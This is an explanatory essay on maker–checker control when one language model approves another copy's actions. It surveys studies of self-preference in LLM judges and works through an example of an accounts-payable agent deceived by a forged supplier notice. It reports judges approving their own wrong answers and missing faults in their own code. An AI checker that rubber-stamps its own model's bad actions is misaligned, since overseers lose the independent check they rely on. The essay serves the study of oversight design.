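# Self-preference and self-verification limits when language models approve their own actions

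## Maker–checker control and the independence it assumes

Maker–checker control, which bankers also call the four-eyes principle, is a common rule in banks that no employee can complete a transaction alone. One employee, the maker, enters a payment or a change to a customer's record. A different employee, the checker, reviews the entry and approves or rejects it. A fraudulent payment gets through only if both employees are dishonest, or if one is dishonest and the other is careless. An honest mistake gets through only if the checker misses it too.

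Software companies now build maker–checker controls out of language models, with one copy of a model proposing an action and another copy approving it. The value of the second approval depends on the two parties making mistakes independently. Bankers seldom need to spell out this assumption because two employees naturally bring their own memories, habits and suspicions to the work. Two copies of the same model may lack these differences and so make the same mistakes.

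### Separation of duty

Maker–checker control is based on separation of duty, the principle that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) illustrates it with purchase orders. Someone who can both create and approve an order can invent one and take the money. If different people must do the two steps, the theft requires at least two people to conspire, which is riskier than stealing alone.

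Banks and armies used this principle, sometimes called "the two-man rule", long before computer scientists did. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, trace its first appearance in computer security to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. The owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. But if one keyholder is deceived, the second key helps only if the same lie doesn't also deceive the other keyholder.

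Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security policy gave a further reason to split the work. As Li and colleagues recount, Clark and Wilson observed that computers normally have no sensors on the outside world, so a program cannot directly establish that the goods listed in its database are in the warehouse. They proposed breaking each operation into parts and having a different person execute each part. The accuracy of the record then depends on several people with some first-hand knowledge of events, such as the person who placed the order and the person who saw the delivery. Simon and Zurko report that Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing these people at random, so that would-be conspirators would end up on the same transaction only by chance.

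Li and colleagues state the principle generally. For a task with *n* steps, the policy requires at least *k* different users to complete it, where *k* is no larger than *n*. For example, a purchase might have four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming the delivery, and authorising payment. If the firm can't spare four people, it could require only three, provided that whoever orders the goods never authorises the payment for them.

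### Static and history-based rules

A static rule fixes in advance who may perform each type of step. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, supervisors authorise payment, and nobody holds two of these roles. Nash and Poland objected in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that offices do not work like this. An idle purchasing officer will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor will verify a complicated one, but officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Nash and Poland therefore proposed a per-invoice rule, under which a user may perform a step if the user has permission for that type of step and has performed no other step on that invoice.

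Enforcing such a rule requires a record of who has already acted. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) attaches that record to the item being processed. In his example, a cheque voucher lists its steps and the role that must perform each one: a clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. After each step, the system replaces the role with the name of the person who acted. If Tom, a clerk, prepared the voucher, the system will not let him issue its cheque, though he may issue cheques for vouchers that other people prepared. Simon and Zurko call the most general version history-based separation of duty. Under it, one person's roles may together grant every permission a task requires, but that person may not use all of them on the same target.

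Static rules can also fail when a user's permissions change over time. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who orders goods. His employer then revokes his permission to order and gives him permission to authorise payments, and Bob authorises payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once. Role-based access control, which gives users permissions through their roles, does not solve this by itself. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard role-based model cannot express Nash and Poland's rule, and they extended it with an execution history so that it could.

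The history must also cover related records. Sandhu points out that a supervisor who created an account should not approve cheques drawn on it, even though the account and the cheque are separate objects with separate lists of steps. Similarly, someone who entered a supplier's bank details should not approve payment of that supplier's invoices.

All of these rules compare identities, so they are only as good as their definition of a different party. Nash and Poland describe a commercial device, the RGL250, whose manufacturer chose an unusually strict definition. Financial institutions used this hand-held unit to generate authentication codes for payment instructions. It produced a code only after two officers had approved the instruction, one from a team called Green and one from a team called Yellow. To impede collusion, managers activated one or two officers from each team each day. Two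 Green officers could not approve an instruction together, even though they were different people with different passwords.

### Two instances of one model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An operator can run many sessions on the same weights at once. Each session is an instance, with its own conversation (its context) and session identifier. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture and training but can differ in size and weights. A checker works in a fresh context if it starts in a new conversation and sees the proposed action as material supplied by someone else.

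An agent, meaning a language model with access to tools, might handle a company's accounts payable. It receives an invoice for £48,000 from a long-standing supplier, along with a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The amount matches the order and the goods have arrived, so the agent updates the bank details and proposes the payment. A second instance of the same model reads the invoice, the notice and the proposal, and approves the payment. If a fraudster wrote the notice, the company has lost the money, and both instances relied on the same forged notice.

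Large software vendors recommend something close to this arrangement. Microsoft's guidance for software architects describes a maker–checker loop as a form of group chat between agents, in which the maker creates or proposes something, the checker criticises it, and the proposal goes back and forth in fixed turns. In Microsoft's training unit *Use group chat orchestration*, the cycle repeats until the result is satisfactory, and Microsoft's *Agent Factory* lists the pattern among those that enterprises already combine. Amazon Web Services describes nearly the same loop in *Evaluator reflect-refine loop patterns*, where a generator produces an output, an evaluator reviews it against a rubric, and the generator or a new agent revises it until it meets the criteria, wins approval or reaches a retry limit.

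The checker in these loops shares its name with a bank's checker but has a different purpose. A bank's checker reviews a proposed action and can stop it before it becomes irreversible. The checker in these loops works more like an editor, whose main job is to improve the next draft. Missing a fault is therefore more serious at the bank, where it can mean paying a fraudster rather than leaving a document weaker.

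Microsoft advises builders to isolate agents from each other, "with single points of failure not shared between agents". Its examples, separate computing resources and the risk that agents calling one hosted model at the same time will hit rate limits, both concern availability. A model that both agents share is also a single point of failure for judgment, which neither example addresses.

Suppose the company now enforces separation of duty with a history-based rule that the session approving a payment must not be the one that proposed it. The accounts-payable pair passes because the maker and checker ran in different sessions and the log shows two identifiers, even though the same weights produced both decisions. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, each session can be a principal, the entity that receives authorisations and is the system's unit of accountability. Simon and Zurko noticed that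 one user may have several principals, and they proposed grouping all of a user's principals because duties have to be separate between users. This grouping is fairly obvious for people, but for models someone has to decide whether to group by session, weights or model family.

Li and colleagues treat separation of duty as an objective and a ban on holding two roles as one mechanism for reaching it. They warn that administrators who confuse the two can satisfy the mechanism while missing the objective. Requiring different session identifiers is also a mechanism, and it can be satisfied without meeting Needham's objective that no single accident or deception should be enough to compromise the system.

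In 1990, Sandhu considered how maker–checker control should work when programs make the decisions. He wanted separate programs for preparation, approval and issue, and he applied the separation to the people who code, maintain and install them, so that no one programmer could modify all three. Some of his contemporaries thought one program could handle all three steps, provided its programmer did not also operate it. Applied to language models, Sandhu's reasoning would make independence depend on what shaped the models' decisions, rather than on whether they run in separate sessions. By that standard, two instances with identical weights resemble one program started twice, because they come from the same training process. The analogy is imperfect, since a model's instructions and context also shape its decisions and an operator can vary both.

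### How a model delivers a verdict

A language model judges by generating text. The operator gives it the material and instructions, and its answer contains the verdict. The three main forms of verdict are a score (say, from 1 to 10), a choice of the better of two texts, and an answer of approve or deny, sometimes with reasons.

Evidence from one form of evaluation does not necessarily apply to another. Only approve/deny corresponds directly to the bank's control. A choice between two texts shows which one the model prefers, but the preferred text may still be bad, and a payment usually arrives with no alternative to compare it with. A score becomes an approval only when someone sets a threshold. If a model scores its own work half a point too high, the error makes no difference to a proposal far above the threshold, but it gets one just below the threshold approved.

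### The bad actions that run

A checker's miss rate, *m*, is the share of bad actions that it approves, and its false alarm rate is the share of good actions that it rejects. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Both are needed to describe a checker, because a useless one that rejects everything still has a miss rate of zero.

Let *p* be the share of the maker's proposals that are bad. The share of all proposals that are both bad and executed is then

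*p* × *m*.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad, so *p* is 5%. With a miss rate of 20%, the checker stops 40 of the bad payments and lets 10 through, which is 1% of all proposals. If the false alarm rate is 4%, the checker also rejects 38 of the 950 good payments. Someone then has to sort through 78 rejections, about half of them mistaken. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the checker, because one that approved all 1,000 proposals would be right 95% of the time without stopping any bad payments.

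The loops that Microsoft and AWS describe complicate the count because the maker can resubmit a rejected proposal. If the maker submits each bad payment up to three times without changing it, and the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that the payment is eventually approved is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. About 24 of the 50 bad payments would then run. Real loops may behave differently, since the checker's criticism may lead the maker to drop the payment or only to write a more persuasive justification. In either case, the relevant *m* is that of the whole loop, not of a single check.

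The product *p* × *m* is exact without assuming independence, provided that *m* is the miss rate on this maker's bad proposals. Using a miss rate measured on other cases does assume independence. A vendor might test the checker on a hundred invented frauds, find that it misses five, and predict that 2.5 of the 50 bad payments will run. But the maker has already filtered the cases. A competent maker doesn't propose crude frauds, so the 50 bad payments that reach the checker are ones that got past a model with the same weights. The checker could miss 5% of the invented frauds but 60% of those 50 payments, in which case 30 would run. How often the maker and checker fail on the same cases has to be measured.

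Researchers describe this distinction with two terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. A model judges on-policy when it judges what it has just generated, and off-policy when it judges material from another model or a person. The invented frauds give an off-policy miss rate, but a company whose maker and checker are the same model needs the on-policy rate for the formula. Measuring that rate takes far more work than testing with planted errors. At a *p* of 5%, someone must review about 1,000 real proposals by hand to find 50 bad ones, and a miss rate of 20% on those 50 would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

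## How self-preference is measured and how much of it is bias

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above the output of others. Most of the evidence comes from models that grade answers, which researchers call judges. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards and to select training data, so a judge that favours its own output can distort both. Zheng and colleagues gave the tendency an early name, self-enhancement bias, in their 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They also listed two other faults of model judges: the order and the length of the answers sway their grades.

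A judge that prefers its own answer because that answer is better has made no mistake. Before counting self-preference against a model as a checker, researchers therefore need to measure how much of it is not explained by the quality of the model's answers.

### Why counting wins is misleading

The naive measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. Suppose each of three judges compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right.

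| Judge | Own answer right | Picks itself when right | Picks itself when wrong | Picks itself overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| B | 30 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 45% |
| C | 80 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The naive measure makes judge A look much more biased than judge B, but A never wrongly picked its own answer, while B did so 15 times. An obvious fix is to subtract the share of questions on which the judge's answer deserved to win. This correctly gives 0 points for A and 15 for B, but it also gives 0 for C, even though C picked its own answer on 16 of the 20 questions it got wrong.

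Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write out why the subtraction fails. If *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, *l* the rate at which it picks itself on those questions, and *h* the rate at which it picks itself on the rest, then the subtraction gives

(1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × (1 − *l*).

The first term is credit the judge didn't earn, and the second is merit it failed to recognise. For judge C both terms are 0.16, so they cancel. In a payment system the first error is much worse, because it sends money to a fraudster while the second only delays a good payment, so the number to measure is *h*.

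Real data produce the same confusion. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from those families, and computed how much more support each judge gave its own family than the others. This score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. Qwen, the strongest family, seemed heavily biased at 0.160, and Yi, the weakest, seemed neutral at −0.004. With the effect of quality removed, both scored 0.076.

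### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with an answer key to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. The questions were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of Python programming tasks with tests (MBPP+). The judges were eleven models from 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 72 billion parameters, four Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion, and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

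The judge compared two anonymous answers to a question and either picked the better one or called a tie. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Chen and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picked a different winner each time, they recorded a tie.

Stronger models preferred their own answers more. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and how often it picked its own answer was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. Most of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a math problem that only one of the two models being compared had solved, it was right about 97% of the time, and on the other two tasks it was right about 85% of the time. When Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest judges, picked its own answer to factual questions, it was right 33% of the time.

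Harmful self-preference occurs when a judge model favours its own output even though it is objectively worse. Chen and colleagues measured it on questions the judge had got wrong and its opponent had got right. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics, 73% on factual questions and 63% in programming. The rates for Llama-3.2-3B were 33%, 30% and 44%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to favour their own answers when they are wrong.

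The stronger model could still be safer. If a weak model gets 40% of its answers wrong and endorses a third of those, it endorses wrong answers on 13% of all questions. A strong model that gets 10% wrong and endorses 86% of those would endorse wrong answers on 9%.

The trend also has exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B is far better at mathematics than Llama-3.2-3B, yet its harmful rate in mathematics was almost the same, at 34%. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% is based on few cases, because a strong model seldom loses to a weak one. Chen and colleagues averaged its rates against seven opponents, and against five of them the rate was exactly 100%. Roytburg and colleagues counted 20 wrong answers for this judge when they reran the experiment.

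Letting the judge reason before its verdict lowered the harmful rate. Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave a verdict immediately, judges that first wrote a short chain of reasoning, and versions of the same base models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. In mathematics, the short chains averaged roughly 100 to 240 tokens (word fragments) and the long ones 800 to 1,500. The harmful rate fell at each step for all five pairs of models on all three tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 50% to 30% to 5% in programming, but only from 76% to 57% to 56% on factual questions. Longer reasoning may expose a bug, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The last step also changed more than the length of the reasoning, because the DeepSeek versions are different models and judged their own, different mistakes.

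### Judges that err whoever wrote the answer

Roytburg and colleagues object that a harmful rate such as 86% may not measure favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong lacks some knowledge or skill that it probably also needs to judge other answers to that question. They compare the model to a student who can't solve a problem and then has to guess at the multiple-choice version. Such a model would often pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and when that answer is its own, the error looks like self-preference.

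They test this with what they call an evaluator-quality baseline:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to the answer key. For tasks with no key, such as translation, a panel of other models decides which answer was better.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability it assigns to choosing its own.
3. Find other models, called proxies, whose answers to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
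4. Put a proxy's answer in place of the judge's own, keep everything else the same, and record the probability that the judge chooses it. If there are several proxies, average over them.
5. Subtract the proxy's probability from the judge's own.

In symbols, the excess on question *x* is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own, reference) − *s*(*x*, proxy, reference),

where *s* is the probability of choosing the first-named answer. A paired t-test then shows whether the average excess is reliably above zero.

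Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers a probability of 54% on average and the proxies' wrong answers 34%, an excess of 20 percentage points. The 54% is lower than the 86% figure partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and the proxies' 38%. By the older measure, it favoured itself on a third of the questions it had failed, even though it was slightly more likely to choose a proxy's wrong answer than its own.

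Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to the experiments of four earlier studies, including Chen's, with nine datasets and 16 models. Most of the models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 judged news summaries. In the abstract, they report that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that the significant half contains nearly all of the bias. But in the introduction and conclusion, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' unreliability on hard questions and report that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline.

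The detailed results fit the account in the introduction and conclusion. They show that the 51% counts experiments, not individual questions, and that the 89.6% is the part of the effect that disappears when another model's bad answer replaces the judge's own. The results cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. The excess over the proxies is significantly above zero in 28 of them (52%), and those 28 hold only about 54% of the original effect, not 89.6%. Averaged over all 54 with equal weight, judges gave their own losing answers a probability of about 40%, and the excess was about 3 points, or 7% of the effect, which is close to the reported 10.4%.

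The remaining excess varies by model and task. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points on factual questions and −4 in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's excess was well above zero on all three of Chen's tasks. In programming, its raw rate of 26% was among the lowest of the eleven judges, but its excess of 10 points was the highest, so a developer using the raw rate to find the most biased judge would have missed it. A statistically non-significant result also doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9 points in mathematics just missed significance in a test with only 29 questions.

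The baseline requires the proxy's answer to lose to the reference, but that answer can still be better or worse than the judge's. GPT-4 gave other models' losing news summaries about 20 points more than its own. Its proxies included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, newer models that may have written better summaries, so the gap may not reflect a bias against its own work. On the tasks with answer keys, Roytburg and colleagues could check for this by using only proxies that had made the same mistake as the judge. Most results changed little, although the average excess for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 4 points to 13.

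The benefit of reasoning was inconsistent when retested using only short chains. Qwen2.5-14B's excess self-preference fell from 13 points to 10 on factual questions when it reasoned first, but rose from −3 to 18 in mathematics. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without making it less partial to its own answers.

### Itemised criteria

Comparing two answers is an unusual way to check work. Many evaluators now give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and ask whether a single answer meets each one. This might be expected to leave little room for favouritism, because the judge sees no competing answer and gives no score that it could inflate.

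*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for self-preference bias using criteria that a program can verify. Some criteria come from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. Others come from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is that code passes a particular test. The twelve judges are GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models and two Llama 4 models.

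Pombal and colleagues measure a judge's miss rate, which is how often it marks criteria as met when the answer fails them. They divide the judge's miss rate on its own answers by its miss rate on answers from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. The ratios were 1.7 and 1.8 for the two Claude models, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5. On IFEval, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

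GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still reject most of its own bad code. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so it probably missed very few faults in other models' code, and dividing by a small miss rate gives a large ratio. If it missed 1% of the faults in others' code, for example, it would miss 20% in its own. The ratio also compares different mistakes, since the faults in GPT-5's code are likely to be subtler than those in a 4-billion-parameter model's code. A ratio of 20 therefore shouldn't be read as 20-fold favouritism, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for the difficulty of the item and the quality of the judge.

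Even so, GPT-5's off-policy miss rate, measured on other models' code, could understate its on-policy rate by a factor of 20.

Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on IFEval, using only the open models. Judges showed much more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when using the rubric. Scoring a single answer produced about as much self-preference as the rubric. They suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own text. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

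### Open-ended answers

Medical advice has no answer key that a program can apply, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the truth on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. GPT-5's miss rate on its own answers was 1.5 times its rate on unrelated models' answers, and it overestimated its own performance by about 4 points. Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, with a ratio of 0.7.

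Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer, so they did not need a true verdict. They gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B). Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

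All eight models ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when judges ranked the answers without a rubric. Telling judges who had written each answer reduced the preference by 0.09 places, so hiding the author's name does not remove it. In 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the preference was about half as large.

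This comparison removes differences in quality, because every judge ranks the same text, but it doesn't separate favouritism from taste. A model that prefers thorough answers will tend to write them, and will rank them highly whoever wrote them. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the author or the other seven judges ranked the answer correctly.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less uniform results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They collected answers to 100 everyday requests from twenty models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast and several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both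 presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Taste still affects these figures too, although Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline also removes matters of style. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in them will still pick its own answers more often than arbitrary ones.

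Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference varied by task. On everyday requests, it was the most self-critical of the twenty models Yang tested. It was roughly neutral on IFEval and HealthBench, and 1.8 times as likely to miss a fault in its own code as in an unrelated model's. A model doesn't appear to have one level of self-preference across tasks, so a company can't apply a figure measured on other tasks to payments.

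### Preference for one's own family

Checking a model's actions with a different model from the same developer would avoid self-preference in the strict sense, but the study by Awuni and colleagues suggests that some partiality would remain. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models, and no judge evaluated an answer it had written. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

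To remove the effect of quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the model family that wrote the answer fixed and varied the judge. Each comparison divided one point between two answers, so the average score was 0.5. Qwen answers received 0.62 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.54 from the other three judges. In all four families, the judge scored its own family's answers higher than the other judges did, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. The gap didn't shrink when the analysis included quality ratings from human readers, although those readers agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the items.

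The true effect may be larger, because Awuni and colleagues scored a case as a tie if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. This happened in 55% of cases, and scoring them as ties hides any preference. Among the consistent verdicts, the lift was 21 points. The researchers don't offer this as a better estimate, since dropping the inconsistent verdicts also changes which judges and questions count most.

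Pombal and colleagues found that judges are lenient toward models from their own family on verifiable criteria too. If this preference were strong, leaving out proxies from the judge's own family should have increased the excess in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, but it made almost no difference. Family preference therefore seems to exist but to be modest.

### From comparison to approval

Chen's harmful rate, Ansari's difference in rank and Awuni's family lift can't serve as the miss rate *m* because they all depend on rival answers, which a checker doesn't have.

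Removing the competing answer could raise or lower the miss rate. It could raise it because seeing a correct answer beside a wrong one helps the checker notice the error. For example, a checker that saw a payment to the supplier's real account next to one to a fraudster's account would have an obvious reason to ask why they differed, which it would not have if it saw only one payment. Removing the competing answer could also lower the miss rate because the checker could no longer favour its own answer over another, and Pombal's comparison of formats suggests that this reduces the bias.

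Pombal's rubric experiments are the closest match to approval because the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single piece of work. A payment check can take the same form, with questions such as whether the amount matches the order and the account number matches the one on file. The match is still loose because the judges graded text and code rather than actions with consequences, and they saw the work in a fresh context. A checker that continues the maker's conversation may also show self-attribution bias, meaning it is more lenient toward an action because the conversation presents that action as its own.

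The objection of Roytburg and colleagues also applies to approval, but it is less reassuring there than for leaderboards. A judge that is equally bad at spotting every model's mistakes does little harm to a leaderboard, but a company paying invoices loses money on a bad payment whatever the reason it was approved. Suppose a checker approves 30% of the bad payments that its own model proposes and, on the same invoices, 27% of equally bad payments that other models propose. Favouritism accounts for 3 points, so making the checker impartial would reduce the approval rate for its own model's bad payments by at most 3 points. The full 30% therefore belongs in *p* × *m*.

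## Why a model favours its own text

A checker may favour its own model's proposals for any of three reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. It may recognise the text as its own, in which case disguising the author should help. It may favour any text that resembles what it would have written, in which case the company needs a different model as checker. Or it may respond to a label saying the text is its own, in which case hiding the label should be enough. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on judges that compare or score answers.

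### Self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that this ability causes self-preference. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise them. They then showed each model its own summary beside one from another source and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

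GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It did much worse when it saw one summary at a time, because it very rarely labelled any summary as its own, even when it was. The other two models were close to chance. GPT-3.5, for example, gave its own summaries an average probability of 54% on XSUM and 48% on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, at 71% on XSUM and 91% on CNN/DailyMail.

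Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so Panickssery and colleagues changed the models' ability to recognise their own text by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Training GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries of 500 XSUM articles raised its recognition score on other XSUM articles from 54% to 90%. Its preference score also rose, from 58% to 90%, although the model was not trained on preference. Training on one collection also raised both scores on the other. Across all the fine-tuned versions, preference scores increased roughly linearly with recognition scores.

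As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and preference scores had the same linear relationship in these versions. When GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score on that dataset fell from 48% to 17% and its preference score from 43% to 19%. The researchers take this as evidence that the fine-tuning procedure did not create the link between the two scores.

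The control results also fit a simpler explanation. The recognition and preference prompts are almost identical, and both require the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to choose by length may have kept doing so whichever question it received, and a model trained to pick its own summary may have kept picking it when asked for its preference. The two scores of each fine-tuned GPT-3.5 version are usually within 5 percentage points of each other, as expected if the models treated both prompts the same way.

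Causation could also run the other way, with a model judging a summary to be good and inferring that it wrote the summary. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' own summaries and found that it had not. Evaluators gave the new summaries an average score of 46% against the originals. This doesn't rule out that models sometimes use quality to guess authorship, and the researchers describe their results as evidence for the causal claim but not validation of it.

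### Recognition in newer models

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then read every text, one at a time, and answered whether they had written it. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the long texts, only four models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

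In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to the format of the test. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Accuracy was generally higher when a model compared two texts, as in Panickssery's main experiment, than when it was shown only one, as in Bai's.

They also found that models tend to claim good writing as their own. A model recognised its own text more accurately the further it led the other model on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Models were almost perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one, because they claimed the stronger model's text. In comparisons of two texts, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the task. This fits Bai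 and colleagues' finding that models' written reasoning often associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude.

Quality does not fully explain why a model favours its own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an author with the same Arena rating. In the test closest to a checker's position, which presents a single text in a user's message, 19 of 23 model configurations were reliably above chance, though accuracy was generally closer to 50% than in comparisons.

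St. Amand and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a different test of preference. They trained three small models to recognise their own text and had them rank many models' answers to 805 instructions. When the training used pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and Qwen 3 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven training conditions. When they trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places.

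Ranking many answers differs enough from choosing "1" or "2" that the models can't simply have repeated a trained response. But the training also rewarded GPT-OSS for picking text in Qwen's style, and this might have produced the preference even if the prompt had never mentioned authorship. A control that rewarded the model for picking Qwen's text for some other reason would help separate the two explanations.

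### Disguising the author

If ordinary, untrained judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, disguising that text should reduce the preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, recognising an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63.

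Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Mahbub and Feng report these results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Picks the other model's right answer, before → after | Recognises its own text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
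| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms made the judges 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse, since judges reacted much less when the altered answer belonged to another model, and human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples. Still, Mistral-Small improved the most even though it hardly ever recognised its own text, which is hard to explain by recognition alone.

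Results on code raise the same doubt. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite the judge's faulty programs in a different style while keeping their output the same. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the rewrite raised how often it picked GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct program over its own faulty one from 23% to 55%. The rate at which it recognised its own program in those comparisons stayed at about 14%, so the new style probably helped in some way other than making the program harder to recognise.

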